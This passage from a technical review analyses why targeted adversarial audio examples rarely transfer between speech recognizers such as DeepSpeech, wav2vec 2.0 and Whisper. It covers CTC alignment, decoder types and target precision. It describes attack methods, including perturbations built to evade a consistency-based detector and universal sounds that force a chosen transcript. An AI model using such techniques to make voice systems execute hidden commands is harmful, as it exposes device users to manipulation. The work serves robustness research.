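Removing the second half of the adversarial recordings changes the words transcribed from the first half, while the first half of the ordinary recording gives nearly the same words either way. Yang and colleagues used this difference to detect attacks by comparing the transcript of the first half alone with an equally long part of the full transcript. In pairs of one adversarial and one ordinary recording, this measure rated the adversarial one less consistent about 93% of the time on both LibriSpeech and Common Voice.

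They then tried to make adversarial recordings that would pass the check. First, they attacked the two halves separately and joined them. Each half worked alone, but the joined recording produced a different transcript, whereas joining halves of ordinary speech barely changes the transcript. In another attempt, they perturbed only the first half and succeeded with 2% of recordings. That result is weaker evidence about context, because the untouched second half still contained clear speech, which the recognizer would be expected to transcribe.

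The results suggest that the perturbation's effect on one letter depends on the perturbation elsewhere in the recording. DeepSpeech processes the audio in both directions, so cutting off the second half changes the hidden states throughout the first. A receiving model that combines distant frames slightly differently could disrupt the target text in much the same way, but this is an inference because Yang and colleagues did not test a second model.

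The dependence on context is also partly a product of the attack. When Yang and colleagues optimised the whole recording and its first half together, the check at the halfway point ranked recordings correctly only 52 to 64% of the time, depending on how they measured the mismatch, where guessing would give 50%. Cutting the same recordings at two-thirds still detected them with 88 to 97% accuracy. When the attack covered three cutting points, accuracy fell to 56–68% at all three. An attacker can therefore make a perturbation less dependent on distant context, but the usual objective does not reward this.

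### What shuffling the audio shows

A recent experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Time Shuffle* (2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues cut recordings into pieces, shuffled them, and found that speech models kept 83.7% of their original performance on average. They concluded that these models rely mainly on local features.

The average covers three tasks, and the speech recognizers did much worse than that average. Keyword spotters, which identify a single command, kept 92 to 98% of their accuracy when Deng and colleagues shuffled three pieces of the recording. Speaker verification systems also did well. For speech recognition, the researchers report only a much gentler test, which kept the phonemes (the individual speech sounds) in order and shuffled the audio within each one.

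| Recognizer | WER on normal audio | Three pieces per phoneme | Five pieces per phoneme |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 2.0% | 20% | 20% |
| Conformer | 2.0% | 24% | 30% |
| CRDNN | 2.9% | 47% | 59% |

Even this raised the WER at least tenfold. CRDNN, the only one of the three models with recurrent layers, was affected most, but the models also differ in other ways. The test leaves the order of sounds across the sentence intact, so it cannot show whether recognizers depend on distant context.

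The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of recording. In ordinary speech, the sound near each word gives strong evidence for it, so a recognizer can transcribe the word even without the rest of the sentence or some detail within a phoneme. In an adversarial recording, only a faint perturbation supports the target text.

Deng and colleagues also used shuffling to improve an untargeted attack. At each step, they added gradients from shuffled copies of the audio, so that the perturbation would depend less on exact timing. Perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 raised the WER to 24.5% on Conformer and 26.3% on CRDNN, compared with 12.4% and 15.8% for the basic attack. This fits the idea that dependence on precise timing limits transfer. But a method that randomly rescales the audio reached 21.9% and 21.0%, so much of the gain may come from adding any kind of variation. The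 WER on wav2vec 2.0 itself was 170%, far higher than on Conformer or CRDNN.

### Failure without recurrence

Transfer can fail even without recurrence. Removing recurrence improved transfer between the small digit recognizers. But wav2letter and wav2vec 2.0 are not recurrent, and targeted examples still failed to transfer between wav2letter models and barely transferred between wav2vec 2.0 models trained from scratch.

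These results are still consistent with a broader version of the explanation, in which examples may transfer less well when each output depends on more of the recording, whatever type of layer connects them. An output can depend on the whole recording in a transformer and on about two seconds of it in wav2letter, while the convolutional layer in the digit recognizers probably covered much less. If so, examples transferred well between the digit recognizers because each output depended on less of the recording, not because the recognizers lacked recurrence.

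Researchers could test whether temporal context prevents transfer by training convolutional recognizers of equal size with windows ranging from a fraction of a second to several seconds. If it does, transfer should fall as the window grows. The main difficulty would be that recognizers with very short windows make more mistakes on ordinary speech, and lower accuracy may itself affect transfer.

### The same encoder with different decoders

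The decoder is the other part of a recognizer that has no close counterpart in an image classifier. For the cleanest comparison of decoders, in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) trained three recognizers on LibriSpeech with the same features and encoder design, a Conformer, which combines a transformer with convolutional layers. The first recognizer used CTC. The second used an attention decoder, like Whisper's, which weights the parts of the audio differently for each token it outputs. The third was an RNN transducer, which moves through the frames in order, as CTC does, but also bases each output on the text produced so far.

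Lu and colleagues looked for a single four-second sound that would make a recognizer transcribe any recording as "thank you". They mixed it into the start of the speech or played it before the speech, and did not try to keep it quiet. The table gives the success rates on LibriSpeech's easier test set.

| Decoder | Sound mixed into the speech | Sound played before the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 98.7% | 99.9% |
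| RNN transducer | 1.9% | 35.7% |
| CTC | 0% | 0% |

The attention decoder failed because it attended only to the first few seconds, output "thank you" and stopped. A CTC model labels every frame, so it still transcribes the clean frames after the sound. The ranking therefore depends partly on the sound's fixed length. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which cover the whole recording, always worked on a CTC model.

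Lu and colleagues optimised a separate sound for each recognizer, so their results don't test transfer between models. They still show that decoder type alone can greatly affect a targeted attack, and they give no reason to expect attention decoders to be especially robust.

More direct evidence comes from Olivier and Raj, who found that targeted examples failed to transfer between two recognizers with shared encoder weights. The source model used CTC and the receiving model used an attention decoder, so the front end, the encoder and its training could not explain the failure. The attack probably changed the encoder's output only in the ways that the CTC layer needed to produce the target. The attention decoder combined the same vectors with different weights and did not produce the target. Changing the decoder can therefore be enough to stop targeted transfer. Untargeted perturbations still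 caused transcription errors when transferred between these two models.

### From CTC models to Whisper and back

Two studies from June 2026 tested untargeted transfer between CTC models and Whisper, in opposite directions.

*Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on live speech. A network takes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a three-second perturbation at an SNR of 20 decibels. The strongest perturbations raised the WER from 2% to 36% on wav2vec 2.0, the source model, and from 2% to 19% on HuBERT. Averaged over twelve timing settings, transfer was weaker from HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0 (8.4% WER) than in the other direction (11.3%).

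Four attack variants hardly affected Whisper-small. Its WER was about 4% on clean speech and never rose above 5.3% under attack. The variants included perturbations made on HuBERT and a single perturbation used for every recording. Even in the three seconds under attack, Whisper's median WER stayed at 0%, while HuBERT's reached 56% in the strongest setting.

*Hearing the Unspoken* attributes this resistance to Whisper's architecture because changing the attack made no difference. That result makes a flaw in one particular attack a less likely cause, but it doesn't show which property of Whisper matters. The paper lists several possibilities: Whisper's decoder may use surrounding words to correct a damaged passage, its log-mel front end differs from wav2vec 2.0's, it was trained on far more data, and its encoder has clean audio on either side of the perturbation. Access to the surrounding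 audio can't explain the difference by itself, because the transformers in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also have access to the whole recording.

Liao and colleagues attacked Whisper-small, and the resulting recordings also caused many errors on CTC models. Their attack slightly changes features of the recording rather than adding noise to it. WavLM, a self-supervised speech encoder, extracts the features, and a vocoder network turns the changed features back into sound. The rebuilt recordings gave a WER of 40% on a HuBERT recognizer and 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer, while human transcribers had a WER of 5.5%. On Whisper-small, the WER was 6.6% when the audio was rebuilt without the attack objective and 75% with it, so the rebuilding itself was not responsible for the errors.

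The two studies do not contradict each other. Liao and colleagues' ordinary waveform perturbations mostly failed to transfer from Whisper to the CTC models, much as the perturbations in *Hearing the Unspoken* failed in the other direction. The successful attack changed the whole recording and limited how much the features could change, so its strength is hard to compare with an SNR of 20 decibels. WavLM is also closely related to HuBERT and has a similar pretraining task, so changes to its features may strongly affect HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, even though the gradients came from Whisper. Nobody has shown that the same attack would work from a CTC model to Whisper.

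### Is the decoder what protects Whisper?

Whisper's decoder does not prevent adversarial examples from transferring to it when the source model is closely related. Nafez and colleagues attacked both fine-tuned CTC models and fine-tuned Whisper models, and the table lists their results alongside those of the June 2026 studies.

| Study | Source model | Receiving model | WER of the receiving model |
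|---|---|---|---|
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 5 to 19% |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | 4 to 5% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-large | 53% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 | 40 to 42% |
| Nafez and colleagues | Two public Whisper models | Their fine-tuned versions | 68 to 110% |
| Nafez and colleagues | Two public CTC models | Their fine-tuned versions | 84 to 110% |

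The fine-tuned Whisper models had an average WER of 88% across three languages, compared with 97% for the CTC models. This small gap suggests that Whisper's decoder does not routinely repair damaged speech. The perturbations were also fainter than those in *Hearing the Unspoken*.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked speech encoders without using a decoder. They optimised one perturbation to move the internal representations of HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and another speech encoder away from their normal values, and to change the MFCCs. They report strong untargeted transfer to recognizers with a variety of decoders. A different decoder therefore appears to offer limited protection against errors when an attack changes the encoder's output.

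Their measurements also suggest that some of Whisper's resistance arises before the decoder. They compared the representations of clean and attacked speech by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity fell to 0.08 in HuBERT's last layer but only to 0.85 in the last layer of Whisper's encoder, although the attack targeted both. The comparison is rough because Whisper's vectors may all point in similar directions, in which case a drop to 0.85 could be substantial.

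Zhang and colleagues attribute transfer to input directions that several encoders are sensitive to. To test this, they extracted the single direction that the encoders' gradients had most in common and perturbed 30 recordings along it. HuBERT's WER rose to 155%, compared with 192% under the full attack and 26% under the full attack with the shared part removed. However, HuBERT supplied some of the gradients, so the 155% doesn't measure transfer to an unfamiliar recognizer.

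All of these tests with Whisper are untargeted. An untargeted attack only has to cause errors, so it can succeed by disrupting the encoder, whereas a targeted attack also needs the decoder to output particular words. The Olivier and Raj result suggests that a different type of decoder is a serious obstacle to targeted transfer. But a difference in decoder type cannot explain why targeted examples fail to transfer between twin DeepSpeech models, which have the same type.

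The three recognizers that Lu and colleagues trained are well suited to measuring how much a difference in decoder type reduces transfer. Researchers could make targeted perturbations for individual recordings on the CTC model, then test them on the other two recognizers and on a second CTC model trained from a different random seed. If the perturbations transferred as poorly to the second CTC model as to the other two, the type of decoder would matter little for models trained separately. If they transferred much better to the second CTC model, the difference would measure the decoder's contribution, with the front end, encoder design and training data held constant.

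## Does CTC alignment tie a perturbation to one model?

Two CTC recognizers can produce the same transcript while assigning its letters to different frames. An attack changes the audio until the source model assigns the target text's letters to some set of frames, and that timing may work only for the source model. If so, an adversarial example could fail to transfer even between two models with the same front end, architecture and training data.

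### One text, many alignments

CTC defines the probability of a text $y$, given the audio $x$, as a sum over alignments:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}(y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t \mid x), \qquad L = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames, $\mathcal{A}(y)$ is the set of alignments of $y$, and $p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to label $\pi_t$ at frame $t$. The word "hi" has 15 alignments over four frames, with an underscore for the blank:

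| Blanks | Alignments of "hi" |
|---|---|
| None | `hhhi`, `hhii`, `hiii` |
| One | `_hhi`, `_hii`, `hh_i`, `h_ii`, `hhi_`, `hii_` |
| Two | `__hi`, `_h_i`, `_hi_`, `h__i`, `h_i_`, `hi__` |

Hannun gives the number of alignments between $T$ frames and a text of $U$ letters with no doubled letters as $\binom{T+U}{T-U}$. For "hi" over four frames, this is $\binom{6}{2} = 15$. Over 50 frames, or one second of DeepSpeech's output, "hi" has 270,725 alignments. A text of 50 letters over 100 frames has about $10^{40}$.

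The CTC loss depends only on the summed probability of all valid alignments. *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2021) points out that a network reaches a loss of zero if it puts all its probability on any single valid alignment. For the transcript "hi", that alignment could be `_h_i` or `h_i_`, so the transcript fixes the order of the letters but not their timing.

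### Why trained models produce spikes

Trained CTC models label most frames as blank with high probability, and each letter appears as a brief spike, often a single frame long. Zeyer and colleagues trace this to how often each label occurs among the alignments. An untrained network gives every label about the same probability, so all alignments are about equally likely. In "hi", blanks can go before, between and after the letters, while each letter has only one place in the order. Across all alignments of "hi" to 50 frames, blanks fill about 58% of the frames on average, and each letter fills 21%.

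The first training steps therefore make the blank more probable. Alignments with many blanks then make up more of the sum, so later steps raise the blank's probability further. Zeyer and colleagues simulated this for a single letter over five frames, where blanks fill 53% of the positions across all possible alignments. A model that could learn only one fixed set of probabilities ended up giving the blank a probability of 72%.

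The gradient shows why one alignment tends to win:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t(s)} = p_t(s) - q_t(s)$$

where $z_t(s)$ is the network's raw score for label $s$ at frame $t$, and $q_t(s)$ is the share of the text's total probability that comes from alignments with that label at that frame. An alignment that holds 90% of the total supplies 90% of $q$, so the gradient mostly strengthens what is already strong. *DESign* (2025), a paper on sign-language recognition, calls this overfitting to the dominant path.

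An attack that minimises the CTC loss follows the same gradient as training, but changes the recording instead of the network. It tends to mainly reinforce whichever alignment of the target text becomes most probable under the source model, although CTC can also spread the probability over several alignments.

### Do separately trained models spike at different times?

The best evidence comes from research on combining recognizers. One way is to average the models' probabilities frame by frame, which works only if the probabilities spike at the same time. Kurata and Audhkhasi (2019), in *Guiding CTC Posterior Spike Timings for Improved Posterior Fusion and Knowledge Distillation*, trained recurrent CTC models on 300 hours of telephone conversations, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the training data. Some models labelled frames with phones (individual speech sounds)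 and others with whole words.

They also trained "guided" models, adding a loss term that rewards spikes in the same frames as a reference model's. The table shows how many of one model's spikes a second model matched in exactly the same frame, and the results of averaging four models.

| Output labels | Training | Spikes matched | Average WER of single models | WER of four models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
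| Phones | Standard | 66.9% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Phones | Guided | 86.6% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Words | Standard | 34.4% | 14.9% | 48.2% |
| Words | Guided | 82.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

With standard training, a third of the phone spikes and two-thirds of the word spikes had no match. Averaging the word models' outputs more than tripled the error rate, even though each model worked well alone. If one model outputs a word in a frame where the other three output a blank, the blank has the highest average score and the word can disappear.

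Kurata and Audhkhasi also found that networks can learn a different timing with little loss of accuracy. Models that read the audio in both directions spiked at completely different times from models that read it only forwards. When they guided a bidirectional model to spike at the same times as a forward-only one, its WER rose only from 11.8% to 12.4%.

These figures don't carry over directly to the transfer experiments, which used models that output letters. Phones are the closer comparison, because a sentence has far more phones than words. The measure is also strict, since a spike that comes one frame late counts as unmatched.

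### Fixing the alignment

Carlini and Wagner developed a second version of their attack that explicitly ties the perturbation to one alignment. They had noticed that the CTC loss can still be lowered by changing the audio for characters that are already correct. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer outputs "ABCX", making the "A" more certain still lowers the loss, although only the "X" needs to change.

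They therefore ran the ordinary attack first, read off the most likely label in each frame and kept that alignment $\pi$ fixed. Starting from the finished perturbation, they then minimised a separate loss for each frame:

$$\ell_t = \max\Big(\max_{s \neq \pi_t} p_t(s) - p_t(\pi_t),\; 0\Big)$$

This loss is positive while some other label is more probable than the chosen one, and zero once the chosen label is the most probable. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the two probabilities, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.) Each frame also has its own weight, because some characters are harder to produce than others. The perturbation's mean peak level relative to the recording fell from −31 to −38 decibels, a reduction of more than half in amplitude.

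The quieter recordings were guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely label in each frame. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match it exactly. Changing the decoding method was enough to spoil the target text even though the probabilities stayed the same, and moving to another model changes the probabilities too.

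This second stage can't be the general cause of poor transfer, because attacks that skip it, such as Olivier and colleagues' attack, also fail to transfer between models without self-supervised pretraining. The ordinary loss may still settle on one alignment, but it keeps rewarding the target text after every letter has the highest score.

### What a shifted spike does to the text

Suppose the source model outputs "hello" over ten frames, as in the first row below. The other rows are invented outputs from receiving models.

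| Labels | Text after collapsing | Difference from the source model |
|---|---|---|
| `_h_el_lo__` | hello | None |
| `_he_l_lo__` | hello | The "e" comes one frame early |
| `_h_ell_o__` | helo | The second "l" comes one frame early and merges with the first |
| `___el_lo__` | ello | The blank beats the "h" |
| `_h_el_lo_o` | helloo | The "o" spikes twice |

The second row shows that a shift can be harmless. CTC accepts any alignment of the target text, so the letters can move as long as they stay in order and a blank still separates doubled letters. Abdullah and colleagues argue that the receiving model has to assign the attacker's character to every frame, which is stricter than what CTC requires.

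Different timing could still do more damage by causing the receiving model to miss letters. For example, a perturbation fitted to the source model might push frame 5 towards "l" and frame 6 towards the blank. If the receiving model tends to output the letter one frame later, it may respond to the push towards the blank and never output the "l". Ordinary speech is less vulnerable because the sound of an "l" usually lasts for several frames, so models that spike at slightly different times can all detect it. This mechanism is plausible, but none of the transfer studies compared the spikes of the source and receiving models on the same adversarial recording.

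### The alignments of "weather"

A small table in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, the 2021 paper that reported transfer for five of ten commands, comes closest to a direct observation. It shows how a recognizer aligned the word "weather" in two synthetic voices and in six adversarial recordings made from host clips of one, two and four seconds. In the alignments below, an underscore stands for one or more blanks.

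| Recording | Alignment | Frames labelled with a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic female voice | `wweeaa_tthherrr_` | 14 |
| Synthetic male voice | `wweea_ttherr` | 11 |
| One-second host, first example | `wwea_t_h_err` | 9 |
| One-second host, second example | `weea_tthherr` | 11 |
| Two-second host, first example | `w_ea_tttheerr_` | 11 |
| Two-second host, second example | `wweaa_tthherr_` | 12 |
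| Four-second host, first example | `ww_eath_err` | 9 |
| Four-second host, second example | `w_eattheerr` | 10 |

According to the paper, the alignments from the one-second and two-second hosts were closer to those of the synthetic speech than the alignments from the four-second hosts were. The position of the blanks supports this, though the number of letter frames hardly does. Both synthetic voices have a blank between "wea" and "ther", as do all four examples from the shorter hosts, but neither four-second example has one. The paper also says that two-second hosts gave better results than other lengths, and suggests that a word squeezed into too little time has features unlike those of normal pronunciation.

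This is very little evidence. The test used one word, with two adversarial recordings for each host length, and the paper gives no transfer rates for the one-second and four-second hosts. Host length also affects how much original sound the attack must suppress and how much room it has for the target text. The paper concludes only that alignment "may impact" transfer.

Its suggestion also differs from the idea of mismatched spikes. A perturbation might transfer better because it contains something closer to the spoken word, which many recognizers would detect whatever their timing. A natural-looking alignment would then be a sign that the perturbation is more speech-like, and might not itself affect transfer.

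### Near misses that rarely appear

If shifted spikes only dropped, repeated or merged a few letters, failed transfers would usually produce text close to the target. A receiving model that lost every third letter would still score about 67% at the character level. But the wav2vec 2.0 models trained from scratch scored hardly better on each other's examples than an unrelated sentence would, and the DeepSpeech tests also produced no near misses for unrelated targets. Timing could explain these results only if it removed nearly all the letters.

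The CTC loss sums over every alignment, so it would still be low if a perturbation produced the target text on the receiving model with different timing. In the curves that Olivier and colleagues plotted for one recording, the loss stayed much higher on a receiving model without self-supervised pretraining than on a pretrained one. The result comes from only one recording, but it suggests that the model without pretraining gave the target text a low probability at any timing.

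The DeepSpeech twins trained with the same random seed are also some evidence against this explanation. Kurata and Audhkhasi's models differed in both initialisation and data order, whereas the twins differed only through small irregularities in the arithmetic. The twins' spikes were therefore probably more closely aligned with each other, yet no unrelated target text transferred between them. However, nobody measured their spikes, and small numerical differences can grow during training.

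### CTC with transfer, and failure without CTC

CTC alone does not prevent transfer, because perturbations transfer between self-supervised models that also use CTC. Olivier and colleagues kept the wav2vec 2.0 design and the CTC loss fixed while varying the pretraining, and transfer was much better between the pretrained models. Pretraining may work partly by making the models' CTC spikes occur at similar times, since models that learn similar features may also output letters at similar times. The study did not measure this timing.

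Evidence from the spoken-digit recognizers is mixed. Transfer became almost certain after the switch to a single label, but that switch removed both the alignment and the need to spell a word correctly. Most examples also transferred in the variant without a recurrent layer, which still labelled every frame, so labelling every frame is not much of an obstacle by itself in a small model. The two results may be compatible because a recurrent layer can delay a letter by many frames, while a convolutional layer with a short window has to output it near the sound. If so, part of the effect of recurrence could come from less consistent spike timing.

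Transfer can also fail without CTC, as it did for the speech denoisers and vision-language models. Cases from speech recognition are less clear. The failures between CTC and encoder-decoder recognizers still involved CTC. Abdullah and colleagues don't name the loss used for their wav2letter models. It may not have been CTC, but the design's original loss also sums over alignments. Testing a targeted attack between two separately trained encoder-decoder recognizers, neither of which uses CTC, would fill this gap.

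### An experiment with guided spikes

Guided training could show how much of the failure comes from timing. Kurata and Audhkhasi's method adds one term to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{guided}} = L_{\text{CTC}} - \sum_{t,s} M_t(s)\, p_t(s)$$

The mask $M_t(s)$ is 1 if the reference model's most likely label at frame $t$ is the letter $s$, and 0 otherwise, including when that label is a blank.

Researchers could train three groups of letter-based CTC models on the same data, each with several random seeds. The first group would have standard training. In the second, a mask from one shared reference model would guide training. The third would use the same mask, shifted by a different number of frames for each model. Guided models are also more accurate, have wider spikes and learn from the same reference, any of which might improve transfer. Comparing the second and third groups would keep these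 factors roughly constant while changing the spike timing.

The researchers would then run the same targeted attack, at the same loudness, on every model. Exact matches might stay at zero in all three groups, so they should also record the character-level score and the receiving model's CTC loss on the target text.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every unmatched spike ruins the transcript, mismatches are independent, and letters behave like the phones in Kurata and Audhkhasi's models. The 13 characters of "open the door" would all match with probability $0.669^{13}$, or about 0.5%, under standard training, and $0.866^{13}$, or about 15%, under guided training. The real effect should be smaller because many shifts are harmless, but even a rise of a few percentage points would be easy to detect. If transfer stayed near zero between models with matching spikes,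 the cause would have to be how the networks respond to the perturbed sound, rather than the timing of their letters.

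## Is a whole sentence simply too precise a target?

Olivier and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the attacker's target rather than on parts of the recognizer such as the front end, recurrent layers, decoder and CTC. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier has to produce one of ten labels, while an attack on a speech recognizer has to produce one particular transcript out of about $10^{26}$ possible five-word transcripts. Olivier and colleagues hypothesize that attacks transfer less well as the target becomes more precise, even if the attacks still work on the source model.

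This is partly true by definition, because a recording that produces the target text also produces a wrong transcript. Targeted transfer therefore can't be more common than untargeted transfer of the same recordings. Nafez and colleagues make the related point that a defence that always kept a recognizer's transcript correct would also prevent an attacker from making it output a chosen one.

A more precise target reduces an attack's success only slightly on the source model but much more on other models. Olivier and colleagues argue that a more precise target forces the attack to rely on more of the patterns that the source model has learned. The optimiser can check all of these patterns against the source model at every step, but it can't check them against the receiving model. If the receiving model responds differently to even a few of them, it can get the sentence wrong.

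### Ranking ten labels

An image classifier ranks every label, so an attacker can make the target more precise by choosing which labels fill several places in the ranking. Zhang and Wu (2019) introduced attacks that force a classifier to rank $k$ chosen labels first, in a chosen order, in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*. Olivier and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. With $k = 3$, for example, the attack might have to make the classifier rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third for a picture of an airplane.

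The attack was developed on a ResNet-18 and tested on a ResNet-50, using 256 images and target sets of $k$ labels, for every $k$ from 1 to 10. For each image, it picked $k$ labels at random, divided the probability randomly among them, and adjusted the image until the ResNet-18's output came close to that division. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on the ResNet-18 for every $k$. On the ResNet-50, the success rate was above 30% for a single label and fell to nearly 10% as $k$ increased.

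Olivier and colleagues gave partial credit, which makes this result stronger than it may seem. They averaged over the $k$ ranks, so an output with two of three labels in the right place scored 67%. If each label had transferred independently at the same rate, the average would have stayed above 30%. Instead it fell to about the score of a model that ranks labels at random, so asking for more labels made each one less likely to transfer.

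However, precision may not be the only reason that transfer fell, because other things changed along with $k$. When the probability is divided randomly among $k$ labels, the top label leads the second by $1/k$ on average, which is 50 percentage points for two labels but only 10 for ten. At larger $k$, the attack therefore aimed for smaller leads, so a slightly different model could more easily change the ranking. The attack also ran for 1,000 steps per label, which gave attacks with more labels more time to overfit the source model.

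### Adding the word "But"

Olivier and colleagues also did the reverse, giving a speech recognizer a less precise target. They trained five small Conformers with CTC on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed. The target text was the correct transcript with "But" added at the start, and they counted the attack as successful if the output began with that word. They used the first 100 recordings of a test set, leaving out seven that already started with "But", and limited the perturbation to an SNR of 30 decibels.

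The attack worked on 96 to 100% of recordings on the source model and transferred to another model in 18% of cases on average. Transfer rates for the 20 pairs of source and receiving models ranged from 11 to 28%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. With 93 recordings per pair, sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the pairs may hardly differ in their true transfer rates.

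Olivier and colleagues compare this 18% with the 0% for full sentences between DeepSpeech models. The comparison would be more convincing if they had also tried full sentences on the Conformers, which differ from DeepSpeech in architecture, size and training data. The scoring behind the 18% was also more lenient, since the rest of the transcript could be wrong. They report no test with random noise of the same loudness. Noise probably adds a "But" far less than 18% of the time, although LibriSpeech utterances commonly open with the word and a recognizer may have learned to predict it at the start.

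### Multiplying the words

The difficulty of a target seems to depend more on how many separate outputs the receiving model has to get right than on how many answers are possible. In the ablation study by Abdullah and colleagues, the small recognizers all chose among nine digits, but some spelled the digit out and others gave it a single label. Examples transferred 42% of the time between models that spelled the digit and 99% of the time between models that gave a label.

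The simplest way to model this is to treat each word as a separate trial. If each word of the target text transfers independently with probability $p$, a sentence of $n$ words transfers with probability

$$P(\text{sentence}) = p^n$$

With the digit recognizers' rate of 42%, this calculation comes close to the measured 4% for four digits in a row. The table extends it to other lengths and to two other rates that Olivier and colleagues measured: the 18% for "But" and the word-level score of 81% on a large HuBERT model, their best result on a self-supervised receiving model.

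| Rate per word | Three words | Four words | Eight words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 42% | 7.4% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 81% | 53% | 43% | 18% |

Even when each word has a high chance of transferring, most eight-word sentences will contain at least one mistake. A study that counts only exact matches can therefore report very little transfer even when most of the words transfer.

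But length alone cannot explain why no examples transferred between the DeepSpeech models. If each word had transferred 42% of the time, "open the door" would have transferred 7.4% of the time. Abdullah and colleagues would then have seen about 170 successes with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 4,800 with PGD, but they saw none. Even if only the 98 original recordings count as independent trials, the chance of no successes would be about one in 1,900. The rate per word must have been lower between the DeepSpeech models than between the digit recognizers.

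The zeros do not show how much lower the rate is, because even a modest rate per word makes a three-word match rare. At 18% per word, 98 independent trials would produce only 0.6 three-word matches on average. DeepSpeech's larger vocabulary could plausibly lower the rate that far. Transfer between the small recognizers fell from 42% to 19% when they had 30 words to choose from instead of nine, and DeepSpeech can output far more than 30.

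Word-level scores give a more direct estimate. If a fraction $p$ of the target words appear in the transcript and other words replace the rest, one minus WER is about $p$. For transfer between the two wav2vec 2.0 models that Olivier and colleagues trained from scratch, this score was 0% in both directions. Extra words in the transcripts could have hidden some matches, but probably not many, because the researchers chose targets about as long as the original sentences.

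The rate per word therefore seems to have been much lower for these full sentences than for "But". This fits the CIFAR-10 result, where each label became less likely to transfer as the attack targeted more labels. If the same happens in speech, $p$ falls as $n$ grows, and whole sentences transfer even less often than we would expect from a rate measured on single words. The evidence is indirect, because the wav2vec 2.0 models and the Conformers differ in architecture and training data.

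### Why words are not independent

The exact probability of getting every word right is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

where $P(w_2 \mid w_1)$ is the probability that the second target word transfers, given that the first one did. The independence model sets every factor to $p$. That is reasonable for four digits joined at random, where one digit gives no clue to the next. In a real sentence, a recognizer that has correctly output "what is the weather" is more likely to output "today" as well.

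A language model strengthens this effect. When Olivier and colleagues added a language model to each of nine self-supervised recognizers, the word-level score rose by 8 to 17 points on all of them. On the large HuBERT model, it rose from 64% to 81%. They explain that the targets were well-formed English sentences, so the language model corrected small mistakes toward the target. If words are matched independently, the HuBERT increase would raise the exact-match rate for a ten-word sentence from about 1% to 12%.

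Successes can also cluster in certain recordings. Suppose 42% of recordings transfer perfectly and the rest fail completely. The transfer rate is then 42% both for each word and for whole sentences of any length. Such clustering makes complete sentences transfer more often than $p^n$ predicts, so the zeros for DeepSpeech are harder to explain by sentence length.

Some parts of a sentence may also be harder than others. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* reported no successful transfer for five commands, but it gives examples of partial transcriptions. "Navigate to my home" came out as "to my home", "share the new version" as "the new version" and "call nine one one" as "one one". All three lack the beginning of the command. The paper notes that DeepSpeech had trouble with the first word of a target, but it does not make clear which recognizer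 produced these fragments. An exact-match test would count them as failures, although they contain half to three-quarters of the target words.

Among the commands that did transfer, length predicted success poorly. Of the 141 recordings of "where is my car" that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, 140 also worked on version 0.2.0, but none of the 92 for "turn off the light" did, though both commands have four words. The shorter "open the website" also failed on version 0.2.0 in all 69 attempts. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the recordings for each command were saved at different stages of one attack on a single music clip. The perturbations were also loud, and a command counted as a success if it appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts.

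An attacker who can accept different wordings, as in a jailbreak of a vision-language model, has a higher chance of success than $p^n$. A voice assistant might accept "switch off the light" in place of "turn off the light", but most random changes to a command would make it useless.

### Close and distant targets

Two targets of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. In the example by Abdullah and colleagues, one possible runner-up to "Mary had a little lamb" is "Mary had a spittle blam". It has five words, as does "what is the weather today", but the speech already supports "Mary had a" on both the source and the receiving model. The perturbation only has to change the last two words, which sound similar to the originals.

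The exponent in $p^n$ should therefore be the number of words the perturbation has to change, not the length of the target text. At 42% per word, a perturbation that changes two words would transfer 18% of the time, and one that changes five would transfer 1.3% of the time. The exponent for "But" is one because the rest of the transcript stays the same. This may be why runner-up transcripts transferred between DeepSpeech models and three-word commands did not.

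Distance also matters when the target is a single label. In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) attacked ImageNet classifiers using target labels from different places in the ranking of labels for the unaltered image. The table shows how well their strongest attack transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50.

| Rank of the target label | Transfer, all images | Transfer, images that fooled the source model |
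|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 38.0% | 44.9% |
| 10th | 21.1% | 26.0% |
| 100th | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| 500th | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| 1,000th | 1.7% | 2.2% |

Every target is one label out of 1,000, so the precision is the same in each row, yet transfer falls by a factor of more than 20 when the target is distant. The last column shows that the drop is not just due to the attack failing more often on the source model.

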